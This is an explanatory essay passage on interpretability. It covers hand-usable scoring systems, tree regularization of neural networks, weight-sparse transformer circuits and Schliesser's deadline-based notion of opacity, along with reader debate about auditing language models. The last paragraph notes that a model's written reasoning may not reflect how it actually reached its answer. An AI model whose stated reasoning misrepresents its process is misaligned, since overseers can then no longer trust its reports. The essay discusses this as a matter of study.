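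The argument has a gap, however, because following a procedure is much easier than discovering it. Training might find a simple rule that nobody knew, and people could then use it to do better than anyone had before. Scoring systems are an example. Rudin describes a collaborator who spent months trying to build a score by hand, adding and removing inputs and rounding weights, before RiskSLIM helped him. A nurse can use such a score in a minute, and it could be more accurate than an experienced doctor's judgement.

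The criterion limits a model to what people can do with its parameters, pen and paper, and the time available, which can be more than they could do without it. For predicting strokes, that may be enough to beat unaided experts. Nobody has found a similarly short procedure for recognising birds or answering questions in plain language. Deep learning isn't designed to find one, since it adjusts millions of parameters at once and normally doesn't favour results that fit on a page.

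A more lenient test would give a person a few hours to study a model, then unlimited time to run it from memory on paper. Tree search would pass because its instructions are short. A large neural network would fail because nobody can memorise its weights, but a decision tree with 1,000 branching points would fail too. This test measures how far a person can compress the model into something they can remember, which is closer to knowing the algorithm (what Creel calls functional transparency) than to tracing a calculation.

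### Training a network to resemble a tree

Developers who need a large network can still try to make it easier to follow. Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Sparsity*, proposed a method called tree regularization, which rewards a network for behaving like a small decision tree. It adds a penalty to the network's prediction error, so that training looks for the parameters *θ* that minimise

prediction error(*θ*) + λ × Ω(*θ*).

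To calculate Ω(*θ*), a program runs the network on the training inputs and trains a decision tree to imitate the network's predictions. Ω(*θ*) is the average number of comparisons the tree makes per input. If the tree needs 4 comparisons for half of the inputs and 8 for the other half, the penalty is 6. The penalty is high when only a deep tree can imitate the network. λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and a lower penalty during training.

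Training calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the total, but a tree's path length changes in jumps. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second neural network to produce a smoothly changing estimate of the penalty from the first network's parameters. This nearly doubled the training time. The resulting networks predicted much better than decision trees trained directly on the same tasks.

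The penalty is close to Lipton's subtype of simulatability for single predictions, but it uses the average path length instead of the longest. A tree that averages 6 comparisons per patient could still need 60 for a few unusual patients.

A larger problem is that the tree is a separate model that only approximates the network. In the experiments, the tree's predictions matched the network's on about 85% to 90% of test cases. A hospital that used the network for 1,000 patients could expect the tree to give a different prediction for about 100 to 150 of them.

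When the tree and the network agree, they are both right or both wrong, so any accuracy the network gains over the tree comes from the few patients on whom they disagree. Its better accuracy on those patients is the only reason to prefer it to the tree, and the tree can't explain the network's outputs for them. If the two were equally accurate, the hospital could replace the network with the tree, which people can step through.

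Rudin argues that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, people can't trust the explanations or the black box. This is a little too strong for tree regularization, because a computer can run both models on each patient and flag every disagreement. The staff would then at least know when the tree doesn't explain the network's prediction. But agreement doesn't prove that the tree describes how the network reached its prediction. Rudin points out that an explanation can match a model's predictions closely while using completely different inputs. For example, a rule based on race could imitate a model that uses only age and criminal history.

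So tree regularization gives people a model that they can step through, but the network that makes the decisions is as large as before.

### Networks with most weights set to zero

In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the network itself easier to trace. They trained small transformers (the type of neural network behind large language models) on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each node had few connections, so a person could see where its inputs came from.

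The researchers then isolated the part of the model that does one narrow task, such as ending quoted text in code with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. They removed as many nodes as they could while the model still did the task well, fixing each removed node at its average value. The remaining nodes and connections are called a circuit. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted text equally well.

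The circuit for quotation marks is short enough to describe in words. Early in the network, one node detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. A later step copies the opening mark's type to the place where the quoted text should end. If this took ten steps for each of 20 tokens, a person could work through it in about 17 minutes and, unlike the clerk with the unlabelled worksheet, would know what the steps meant.

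Stepping through the whole model, however, would take a person much too long. The researchers found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters. Even a model with ten million would take about three years of nonstop work per token, if each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The largest language models would take far longer.

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. For a given size, making the weights sparser made the models less capable, although larger models offered a better balance between sparsity and capability.

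A person who runs a circuit by hand isn't stepping through every calculation, either, because the researchers have replaced the rest of the network with averages. The circuit shows how the model handles typical examples of one task. On an unusual line of code, nodes outside the circuit could change the answer, much as the network's output could differ from its tree's. The method therefore lets a person step through small parts of a weak language model in reasonable time, with each part covering one narrow task.

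### Following the steps in time to decide

Whether this helps also depends on when people need to follow the steps. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, adapts epistemic opacity to decision-makers. He calls a process opaque if the person responsible can't survey the steps from input to output "in a timely manner".

The deadline for the decision sets the limit, which makes Lipton's vague "reasonable time" more definite. A doctor in an emergency may have one minute, which is enough to work through the CHADS₂ score but not the 56-term pneumonia model. An investigator reviewing the same case later may have weeks.

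According to Schliesser, neither users nor engineers can survey the steps of a large language model in real time, and it isn't obvious that they always could afterwards. He expects this to matter more as organisations use the models to replace steps that staff used to be able to check, and redesign their procedures around them. The organisations will then need more people and institutions to monitor the results, which can create new opacity.

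Schliesser is most concerned about learning from failures. After a plane crash, investigators work backwards from the wreckage and the flight recorder to the cause. If a language model contributed to a disaster, investigators may be able to show which of its outputs did the damage but not what inside the model produced that output. He knows of no equivalent of the flight recorder for language models and wonders whether one is possible at a reasonable cost.

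Organisations already depend on people whose thinking nobody can step through. If failing the criterion disqualified a decision-maker, every doctor and judge would be disqualified. In a comment on the essay, Kenny Easwaran suggests that relying on a language model is opaque in much the same way as relying on a human expert, and Schliesser agrees.

Other readers of the essay doubt that the two cases are so similar. One argues that a ruler can send an auditor to find out why officials acted as they did, but no auditor can yet do this for a language model. Another points out that people have long experience with other humans, and that many users expect to rely on language models without anything like training or peer review. A third reader replies that people can test a language model on questions with known answers, and can often learn why it went wrong from the reasoning it writes before answering.

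The tests can show how often a model fails on questions like those tested, and an examination shows much the same about a doctor. The model's written reasoning is less certain evidence because, like a doctor's account of a diagnosis, it may not describe the process that produced the answer.
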